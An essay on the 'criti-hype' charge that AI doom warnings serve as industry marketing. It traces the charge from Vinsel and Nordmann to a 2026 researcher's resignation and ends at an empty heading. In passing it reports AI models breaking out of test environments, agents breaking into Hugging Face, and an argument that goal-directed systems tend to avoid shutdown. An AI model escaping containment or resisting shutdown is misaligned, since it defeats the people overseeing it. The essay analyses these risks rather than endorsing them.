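# Criti-hype and the shared premise that transformative AI is near

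## The criti-hype charge and where it came from

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that depends on, and adds to, its promoters' exaggerated claims. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021, and one of his early examples was a book about online data collection. Since 2023, AI ethics scholars and other sceptics have brought the same charge against doom warnings, which are public statements that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In their view, people who warn of AI doom and people who promise AI abundance both credit the technology with powers it does not have, and both help the companies that sell it.

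### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text by training on enormous quantities of it, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all intellectual work, and Coxon feared systems that would reach that level by improving themselves. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

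Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but that he was worried about what the race would do to it later.

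Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems, said that concern generally rises with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog. Amodei still planned for Anthropic to keep developing AI. By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views.

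Critics answered that such warnings were a familiar sales pitch. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that sceptics see them as part of a push to make AI products "seem all-powerful", and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that investors hear the warning as a recommendation, because a machine that could destroy humanity would also be worth an enormous share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) made the same case in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

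Axios reporters reported the critics' suspicion that the companies wanted higher valuations and rules that favor incumbents, but did not share it. They had spoken with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. They also conceded that outsiders could not verify or assess warnings this vague. These interviews are decent evidence of what staff believe, but much weaker evidence that the staff are right.

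### Vinsel's word and its first targets

Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype" in an online essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. Seymour quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the promoter's whole account of what a product can do, but judges it terrible instead of wonderful.

Shoshana Zuboff was among the first targets. Her 2019 book on "surveillance capitalism" describes platforms such as Google and Facebook as harvesting personal data to predict and modify what people do. According to Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, Vinsel used her work as an example of academic criti-hype because it often repeats bold marketing claims uncritically. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about platforms' power over their users' behaviour, drew the same objection. Törnberg (2025), in *Hype,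 financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism*, finds it telling that a platform was willing to show 38 million viewers what looks like an indictment of its own business model.

Törnberg also explains how this sort of criticism could benefit the firms it targets. When a firm is said to be able to steer the behaviour of millions, scholars see a threat, but investors see future monopoly profits. Investors who believe the story supply capital, which lets the firm gain real power by hiring lobbyists and lawyers, buying rivals and selling below cost for years. Uber's low early fares seemed to prove that its software had made taxis more efficient, but venture capital was paying part of each fare. The growth that followed attracted more investment, and the cycle continued. Törnberg argues that there is little evidence that targeted advertising works nearly as well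 as its sellers or critics suppose.

Törnberg acknowledges that some of these stories began as hype but came true because people believed them for long enough. Uber and Airbnb, for example, now make a profit.

Sharma (2024) gives a clearer example in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, a paper on AI systems that are said to do what no system can. Some software is said to read emotions from faces, although research has repeatedly undermined the idea that expressions correspond uniformly to feelings. In 2021 Jeff Merkley, a US senator, worried that governments could use such software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma argues that this worry might lead to a ban on emotion recognition at protests, which would leave employers and detectives free to use it and would confirm the sellers' claim that the software works. Using two borrowed terms, Sharma says critics focus on "wishful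 worries" about a mythical product and miss the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

Neither Merkley nor Zuboff had anything to sell. Criti-hype in its original sense is a mistake that an outsider can make in good faith, and the charge is correct only if the technology lacks the power the critic attributes to it. Scientific research can settle that question for emotion recognition, but it is still in dispute for the AI systems that worry Coxon.

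### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The argument moved to AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The total later passed 30,000.

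Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied. They had written the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited in a footnote. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) they endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but rejected its picture of AI. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" inflates what automated systems can do, leads people to trust ChatGPT's output uncritically, and shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They also criticised the signatories for leaving out what AI companies were already doing, and named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power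 in a few hands. Harms that AI already does, which also include surveillance, biased decisions, military use and energy demand, are called present harms in this report. The four researchers asked for regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs and makes them answerable for what their systems produce.

The four did not use Vinsel's word, but others soon did. The essay in Umbau, a journal of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, applied the word to the letter and to the newspapers that repeated its claims. Its author agreed that AI is dangerous, but saw the danger in surveillance and data theft and dismissed the idea that a text generator is a step towards a mind. A Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's essay introduced AI doom as something people tell you "when they're selling something".

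The second document of that spring was a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside such threats as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Bender compared them to people who scream about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, and suggested pulling off the mask, as in *Scooby-Doo*.

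These two documents gave the critics different targets. The pause letter called on the leading companies to stop for a while. Those companies' own leaders signed the extinction statement, which did not call on them to stop anything. Goudarzi asked why anyone with such fears about a product would keep releasing and improving it, and from then on the argument centred on the speaker's commercial motive.

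The meaning of the word has shifted accordingly. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign group, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel applied the word to critics who were taken in by companies' marketing, whereas Jones applies it to companies that criticise themselves as a form of marketing. The two charges need different evidence. To show that a critic has been taken in, it is enough to show that the technology falls short, but showing that a company is running a promotion also requires some knowledge of its aims, or at least its revenue.

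### Who is arguing with whom

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticize as a caricature the common newspaper account of two sides, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction, but they find a real disagreement near the root of it. People in the alignment community generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. AI ethics scholars tend to regard that as negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the matter is, what rules would be proportionate, and whether to assume that someone who talks about rogue AI is speaking in good faith.

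The criti-hype dispute involves at least four groups:

- AI ethics scholars, such as Gebru and Bender, study present harms and hold the companies responsible for them.
- Other sceptics doubt the large claims for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are two more: on their normal-technology view, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects will spread over decades, and governments should treat it as such.
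- Pause advocates want frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, stopped or slowed, usually until someone can show that it is safe.
- Accelerationists want AI developed faster because of its benefits.

Many people fit none of these. Hubinger thinks AI may well kill everyone and works at a company that builds it. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, while the socialist magazine Jacobin treated Coxon's fear as a distraction from the damage AI already does. Ted Cruz, a conservative senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) called the extinction scenario absurd and also defended Coxon against people spreading falsehoods about his career.

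Company leaders are the hardest to place, because many of them want to slow down but say they cannot. Their reason is race urgency, the claim that a country or company must move fast because a rival will otherwise get there first. A person can dread the technology and still race, so race urgency is different from accelerationism, though the two are easy to confuse. Seymour thinks the dread even gives people a reason to race, because they believe that if conscientious people do not build the dangerous machine, worse people will. Stanciuc describes the same reasoning more kindly, as a trap in which nobody dares to stop alone. Coxon, who had heard it from the inside, told Axios of what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about China and OpenAI, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

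### Three claims

The criti-hype charge, as people now make it, bundles together three claims that could be true or false independently.

One claim is that doom warnings exaggerate AI's power. It can be tested by comparing what the warners say with what AI systems do, and their forecasts with what later happened. Seymour offers a more philosophical version. People who warn about misaligned AI assume that a system can acquire goals of its own and then further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour argues that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. In his view, researchers ascribe goals to it because doing so predicts its output, then start treating those goals as real causes. Even if he is right, a system with no inner life can still do damage if it behaves as though it were pursuing an aim, and experiments can test whether it does. Huamani recalled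 that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents fell far short of extinction, but people could find them alarming without deciding whether the models had real goals.

Another claim is that warnings benefit the industry, and critics usually have three ways in mind. Warnings may work as advertising, by making a product sound powerful to customers and investors. They may lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or its largest firms, bends the rules to its own advantage. Or they may distract lawmakers and the public from present harms. Bristow and colleagues add recruitment to the list, since work on a technology that could end the world sounds important, and point out that media companies profit too, because doom draws readers. The evidence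 on this claim has to come from share prices, statutes and the attention of lawmakers rather than from studies of what AI can do.

The third and most fundamental claim is that people who warn about AI and people who promise great things from it share the premise that transformative AI is possible and likely within years, and that neither position holds up without it. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call doom and boosterism "two sides of the same coin". If they are right, someone who stops believing that such systems are near loses both the reason to pause and the reason to race. Because this claim is about what the arguments depend on, it could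 be false even if every warning so far had been exaggerated.

### True, sincere, profitable, effective

Much of the quarrel over Coxon comes from confusing four questions about a warning: whether it is true, whether the speaker means it, whom it benefits, and what it causes.

Whether a warning about AI is sincere and whether it is true are separate questions. Marcus considered Coxon a reliable source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but he thought those people were wrong about extinction by 2030. Seymour's article has "sales pitch" in its title, but he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He notes that such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015, years before it had a chatbot to sell. So "This is not a marketing stunt" answers Jones, who describes self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism, but not Seymour, because people can sincerely believe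 their own sales pitch.

A statement can be true even if it benefits the speaker. According to Bristow and colleagues, some AI ethics scholars ask the alignment community only to admit that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. People who fear extinction could admit this without giving up any of their beliefs.

Suppose a chemist at an explosives company finds that its new product is several times stronger than anything miners have handled, and warns that a charge of the usual size will bring the tunnel down on them. The warning is correct and sincere, but it is also excellent advertising, because mine owners pay for strength. A rival who calls it a sales pitch is right that the company gains, but has given the miners no reason to use the usual charge. Coxon's posts have the same structure. He wrote of systems that will soon "hack anything", which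 gives a bank reason to be afraid and an intelligence agency reason to place an order.

The chemist's warning may lead mine owners to buy more of the explosive or the government to ban it, and neither the chemist's motives nor the strength of the product can tell us which. With Coxon, even the size of the response is hard to explain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings from insiders since 2023, several of them by more senior people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views with nearly the same message. Between that resignation and Coxon's warning, Americans turned against data centres, which they blamed for electricity prices, so Coxon was addressing a public that already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which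 a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. This can happen as easily with a true belief as with a false one, so 169 million views don't show whether Coxon's warning is true. They did bring Coxon's fear to the Senate, where Sanders took it as an argument for banning the technology that the companies are supposed to be advertising.

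## What doom warnings and accelerationist promises have in common

A warning can raise a technology's reputation even when the person giving it wants the technology banned. Critics of doom warnings describe a sequence of this kind:

1. A promoter claims that a technology has some power, or soon will.
2. A critic accepts the claim and asks what harm would follow.
3. Journalists, lawyers and officials join in, and argue about how to prevent the harm.
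4. Onlookers conclude that there must be something in the claim, because so many serious people are discussing it.

People can warn of doom or promise progress without lying, but nobody tests their shared claim that transformative AI is near. Once the discussion turns to consequences, anyone who asks whether the technology works at all seems to have missed the point.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

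The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described much the same sequence fourteen years before Vinsel named it. In *If and Then* (2007), he objected to how ethicists wrote about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to bring immortality and direct links between minds and machines, and ethicists were already debating who would have a right to them.

Nordmann accepted the conditional claim that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected when debaters shortened such claims. In the short version, anyone who doubts that research will stop ageing soon is complicit in murder, however remote the prospect. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional", because the first half of the sentence mentions a possibility and the second half treats it as settled. Marc Andreessen,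 a venture capitalist and accelerationist, later made almost the same argument about AI. He wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths which AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, are "a form of murder".

Opponents of a technology can also assume that it is coming. Nordmann called the whole debate about enhancing human beings "future friendly" because all the participants made this assumption, even those who rejected the promised future with outrage. One of his examples was a Guardian article about a prediction that people would routinely use brain implants within 30 years. The journalist asked whether this sounded far-fetched, answered "It's anything but", and cited the fierce debate about such scenarios as evidence. Nordmann noted that she did not base this on any consultation with brain researchers.

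Passages like this one make up most of Nordmann's evidence. They show writers reasoning badly, but he did not measure whether the debate made anyone more confident in the technology.

He did not want people to ignore the future, and he offered global warming as an example of how to think about it. The public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, which didn't require assuming any future breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to stop it.

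Nordmann's paper takes its AI example from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose later book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of runaway AI. In 2006 Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to treat it as a serious prospect. The objection is fair, but in 2026 Bostrom's date looks cautious. Readers who spot a foreshortened conditional still have to check whether its "if" clause is true.

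Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends something close to Bostrom's reasoning. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticises people who dismiss extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". He argues from ordinary risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. But risk managers usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and according to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), Nordmann's critique casts doubt on the word "risk" itself where the probability is entirely unknown. Price's principle gives a government good reason to investigate a danger, even if the government doesn't believe the companies' publicity, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

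### Emotion recognition in European law

Sharma holds up the campaign over the European Union's AI Act as a model of how to criticize emotion recognition, the technology that worried Senator Merkley, without inflating claims about it. In Sharma's account, early drafts of the Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a worry that assumes the software is powerful, and campaigners then shifted attention to the fact that it does not work.

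The documents show that at least some campaigners criticised emotion recognition software from the start for not working. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, mostly just required users of the software to tell people about it. Veale and Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, judged this insufficient and warned that it could legitimise a practice with little or no scientific basis. That August, the digital rights group Access Now expressed "serious doubts" that such systems could do what their makers claimed and called for a ban in its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

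Access Now also explained how a system that does not work can hurt people. If police use it to identify and detain protesters who might be aggressive, a wrong inference can get a peaceful protester detained. One study found that emotion recognition systems attributed more negative emotions to Black people. Canon had installed cameras in its Chinese offices that admitted only smiling workers to certain rooms, so workers had to smile to enter whether or not the software could detect happiness.

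By 2023 campaigners were blunter. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, argued that emotion recognition "will never" do what its sellers claim. They cited a 2019 review of more than a thousand papers, which found no reliable relationship between facial expressions and inner emotional states. In their view, even regulating the software as low-risk would give it undeserved credibility.

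The campaigners won part of what they wanted. According to *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), the final Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. Sharma notes that lawmakers also exempted criminal investigations. The result is nearly the opposite of the protest-only ban that Merkley's fear might have led to.

The Act also kept the sellers' vocabulary. Its preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, but the Act still regulates it under the name "emotion recognition system". *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) gives this as an example of a misleading term in the Act and proposes "biometric pattern classification" instead. That seems a little harsh on the drafters, since the Act defines these systems by their purpose, and a law has to name that purpose even if the product never achieves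 it.

Access Now argued against emotion recognition software whether or not it works. If it works, it invades people's minds, and if it fails, people are punished for feelings they do not have. Warnings of extinction by superintelligence, however, depend on AI being powerful, because a weak system can do plenty of damage in careless hands but will not overpower humanity.

### Bender and Hanna's coin

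In chapter 6 of *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that claims about AI as a whole are inflated. They call the two sides "Doomers" and "Boosters". The doomers include pause advocates and worried company leaders, and the boosters include accelerationists and anyone else who promises great things from AI. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney reprinted the central passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), nine days after Coxon resigned. According to the passage, both sides believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the resulting technology will be autonomous, powerful and, "if we play our cards right", beneficial.

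A belief in inevitability is hardest to attribute to pause advocates, because they campaign to stop AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a 2023 Time article titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that stopping is possible if governments cut off the supply of computer chips and the energy for data centres. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that company heads are frightened of what they are building but generally do not believe that anyone can halt the race, "and I think that's the mistake".

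Many company leaders do believe that transformative AI is inevitable, and that belief has a long history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", whether they look forward to it or dread it. Some think the change is certain. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that it was coming even though nobody could yet predict how, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has called it humanity's "destiny". Others think it is merely likely. Bostrom said it depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither was guaranteed. Even accelerationists can't easily maintain that the change is strictly inevitable. Andreessen, for example, calls delay murder, which implies that he thinks delay is possible.

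Bender and Hanna could fall back on the weaker claim that both sides expect powerful AI to arrive unless somebody prevents it. Most people on both sides do expect this, but the condition "unless somebody prevents it" is compatible with everything pause advocates are asking for.

Most pause advocates expect AI to act autonomously, but that description fits accelerationists poorly. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster and that people will own and control it. Seymour, a socialist, agrees with him on this point.

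Seymour objected in Jacobin that researchers use "goal" as shorthand for what a model regularly does and then treat the goal as a real cause. He thinks criti-hype relies on this shift from shorthand to cause in Bostrom's scenario, where one unintended goal generates others, such as preventing changes to the system's objectives and acquiring resources.

The scenario doesn't require inner goals, though. A player can usually expect a chess program to protect its queen, even though nobody supposes the program wants to win. The program chooses moves by their effect on the result, and it is hard to get a good result without a queen. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. A system that chooses actions by their results will tend to avoid being turned off, because it can bring about very few results afterwards. Seymour's objection still matters for how we treat the evidence. If "goal" only summarises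 what a model did in tests, it is an unreliable guide to what the model will do elsewhere. That should make anyone less confident in predicting either that AI will seize resources or that it won't.

Bender objects to this way of talking for a different reason. In the interview published as KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she said that a sentence such as "AI needs lots and lots of data" hides the people collecting the data and makes the system sound cooler than it is. Bender and colleagues also recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which argues against the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". They are right to worry about who takes the blame, but saying that a model broke in need not excuse its developer. A company can be responsible for a break-in that none of its staff ordered, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite.

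Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect no benefit from building superintelligence with present methods. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a machine would kill everybody, regardless of who built it or why, and that it should therefore not be built. They do not deny that a superintelligence made safely, by methods nobody has yet, could do enormous good, so they share the belief in its benefits, but only as a very distant possibility.

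That leaves power, the only one of the four that pause advocates and accelerationists both assert with little qualification. It is also the one Bender and Hanna most want to deny, and whether people have overstated it is a factual question. Fisher and Severini describe the overlap more carefully than the coin metaphor does. People have to decide whether AI will transform society before they can argue about whether the change will be good, and both sides have decided that it will.

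AI companies are the clearest case of the same people making both the promises and the warnings. In 2015 OpenAI introduced itself by saying that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it. Hanna told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people. She gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity may die out, and said he worked at OpenAI. He had in fact resigned the year before it appeared, because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. People do move between building AI and warning about it, but some of them change their minds in the process.

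### AGI as an argument that ends arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, devoted a chapter of its 2025 report to what it calls the mythology of AGI. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so vague and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's effect on the climate by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. By this reasoning, society should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. This is another foreshortened conditional, used here to justify greater energy use. AI Now adds that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how those fixes would work.

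AI Now thinks that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) has much the same effect as accelerationist promises. In its view, such talk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, supports the idea that the United States must keep them from China, and reduces a broad debate about what AI is for to a choice between faster and slower. It also says the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. AI Now's only support for this large causal claim in that passage is a 2023 magazine article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears.

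One of AI Now's own examples suggests that inflated claims about AI can succeed without doom warnings. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt at broad advances in AI that AI Now calls a universally acknowledged failure. In AI Now's account, hopes of new weapons and fear of falling behind Japan were enough to drive the spending, and doom warnings played no part.

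*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers an explanation of how a false claim about AGI could last so long without anyone exposing it. Ordinary hype is a promise of something soon, and people are disappointed if it does not come. What the paper calls "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check it now. AGI is also vague enough that a company can redefine it after each disappointment and keep its supporters, whereas a product with one defined use, such as insulin, either works or does not. Stories about the future from scientists and engineers take the place of evidence, and the paper calls them "sociotechnical fictions" because people do not recognise them as fiction.

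This is a theoretical paper based on the statements of people who promote AGI, and its account applies only to promises that can't be checked, such as "AI will one day change everything." Coxon's statement that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade includes a date, so it is less like deep hype and much easier to discredit.

### A common ancestry

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the resemblance between the two sides to a shared history. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) takes its name from the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, while longtermists hold that the welfare of people in the far future should be a central moral concern. Gebru and Torres trace the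 bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that its vision of utopia inspires both the people racing to build AGI and many of those who say they want to make it safe. According to Fisher and Severini, Gebru and Torres think this optimism rests less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism.

*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the fear of runaway AI to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1966 described an "intelligence explosion" in which an ultra-intelligent machine designs still more intelligent ones. Good put the promise and the warning in one sentence, saying that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 Vinge argued that competition would add urgency, because there was so much to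 gain that people would stop at nothing to be first.

The simplest version of the marketing charge, that AI companies invented the warning to sell products, is wrong because Good was writing half a century before OpenAI existed. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" for this reason, although he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. An old idea can still be useful to a new company, and its age does not make it correct.

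The ancestry does not make the warning false either. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two of the founders of eugenics, also developed much of modern statistics, and their belief in eugenics does not make a correlation coefficient less accurate. But Gebru and Torres do give people a reason to be careful when counting experts. If many of the hundreds of people who signed the extinction statement took the idea from the same few books, their signatures are weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgements would be. The same is true of agreement among critics who learned from one another.

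### Telling inflation from accurate alarm

The most direct reply to the charge of inflation is that someone who gives a conditional warning does not claim that the condition will be met. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not state that anyone will build it, and someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could agree with it. Coxon, however, said that companies were racing towards such systems now, and the urgency of his message came from that claim. The reply therefore defends the title better than it defends Coxon's thread, and it does not defend anyone who argues as though the condition were already true.

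Nordmann thought critics should focus on visions that justify research somebody is already paying for. In 2007 he could use this test to set aside most talk of immortality. Superintelligence now passes easily, because companies name it as their aim and spend enormous sums pursuing it. But if Belsunces Gonçalves is right that the promise attracted much of the money, funding is evidence of a vision's influence but not of its credibility. Nordmann later asked for a more demanding test. According to *From Nano to Quantum*, he and Arie Rip called for a "reality check" on the quality of a technology's promises before anyone debates its ethics.

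Such a check on a warning about AI would start with how the warner learned of the AI's power. Merkley repeated a company's announcement, but a warner can instead rely on tests that outsiders have run or could run. The check would also cover what the warner expects to see before the catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade is almost impossible to score, since ten uneventful years would be compatible with it and a catastrophe would leave no one to score it. Forecasts that AI will have particular abilities by particular dates can be publicly proven wrong, and a warner who has made several has a record that others can examine.

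Critics of the warnings should also say what evidence would change their minds, including Bender and Hanna, who write that the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that sets out the case against existential risk rigorously and systematically. Sceptics can make their claims testable by naming specific things they think AI cannot do.

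## How far claims about AI's power have been exaggerated

Twenty years ago, many sceptics said what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls how he and his colleagues used to answer people who feared that AI would take over the world. They said there would be plenty of warning, and that the time to panic would be when the warning signs appeared. First, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites. Then AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

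By the middle of September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company had announced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it, but it doesn't settle the case without a force. It cost at least $15 million in computing and built on an approach pioneered by two human mathematicians. Aaronson told his fellow sceptics "No backsies", meaning that they couldn't take back what they had said earlier.

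Aaronson was working from memory, and people tend to remember their old opinions as neater than they were. But sceptics, promoters and worriers have all made written predictions, and the criti-hype charge depends on how accurate those have been.

### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had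 been open since the late 1970s.

Agents also do practical work that used to take skilled people days or months. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

Progress has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluator METR calculated that the error OpenAI's base models make when predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

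### What the sceptics said would happen

Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors answered the pause letter in 2023 by calling both an AI utopia and an AI apocalypse fantasies. Their statement describes the chatbots of that year fairly well, but it is hard to score as a forecast because they gave no date and named no task that AI would fail at.

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may turn out to be right, and METR's figures give them some support. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, so the recent gains probably came from better methods as well as more computing power. But anyone who took the survey to mean that AI would improve slowly was badly misled.

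Bender and Hanna went further in *The AI Con*. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, quotes their description of ChatGPT as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete" and their claim that no "solid evidence" put AI research on a path towards general intelligence. The reviewer objects that the autocomplete remark covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The claim about evidence has held up less well. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may lack much of what people mean by general intelligence, but it is hard to see why it would not count as evidence of progress towards it.

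Some of the claims in Bender and Hanna's book hold up against the reviewer's objections. They wrote that AI does not work and is not helpful for an overwhelmingly large portion of people alive. The reviewer answers that about 15% of the world uses it, but that leaves 85% who do not. The reviewer also finds it inconsistent to say both that AI is useless and that it replaces writers, but an employer can easily save money by replacing a good writer with a machine that writes badly.

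### What promoters and worriers said would happen

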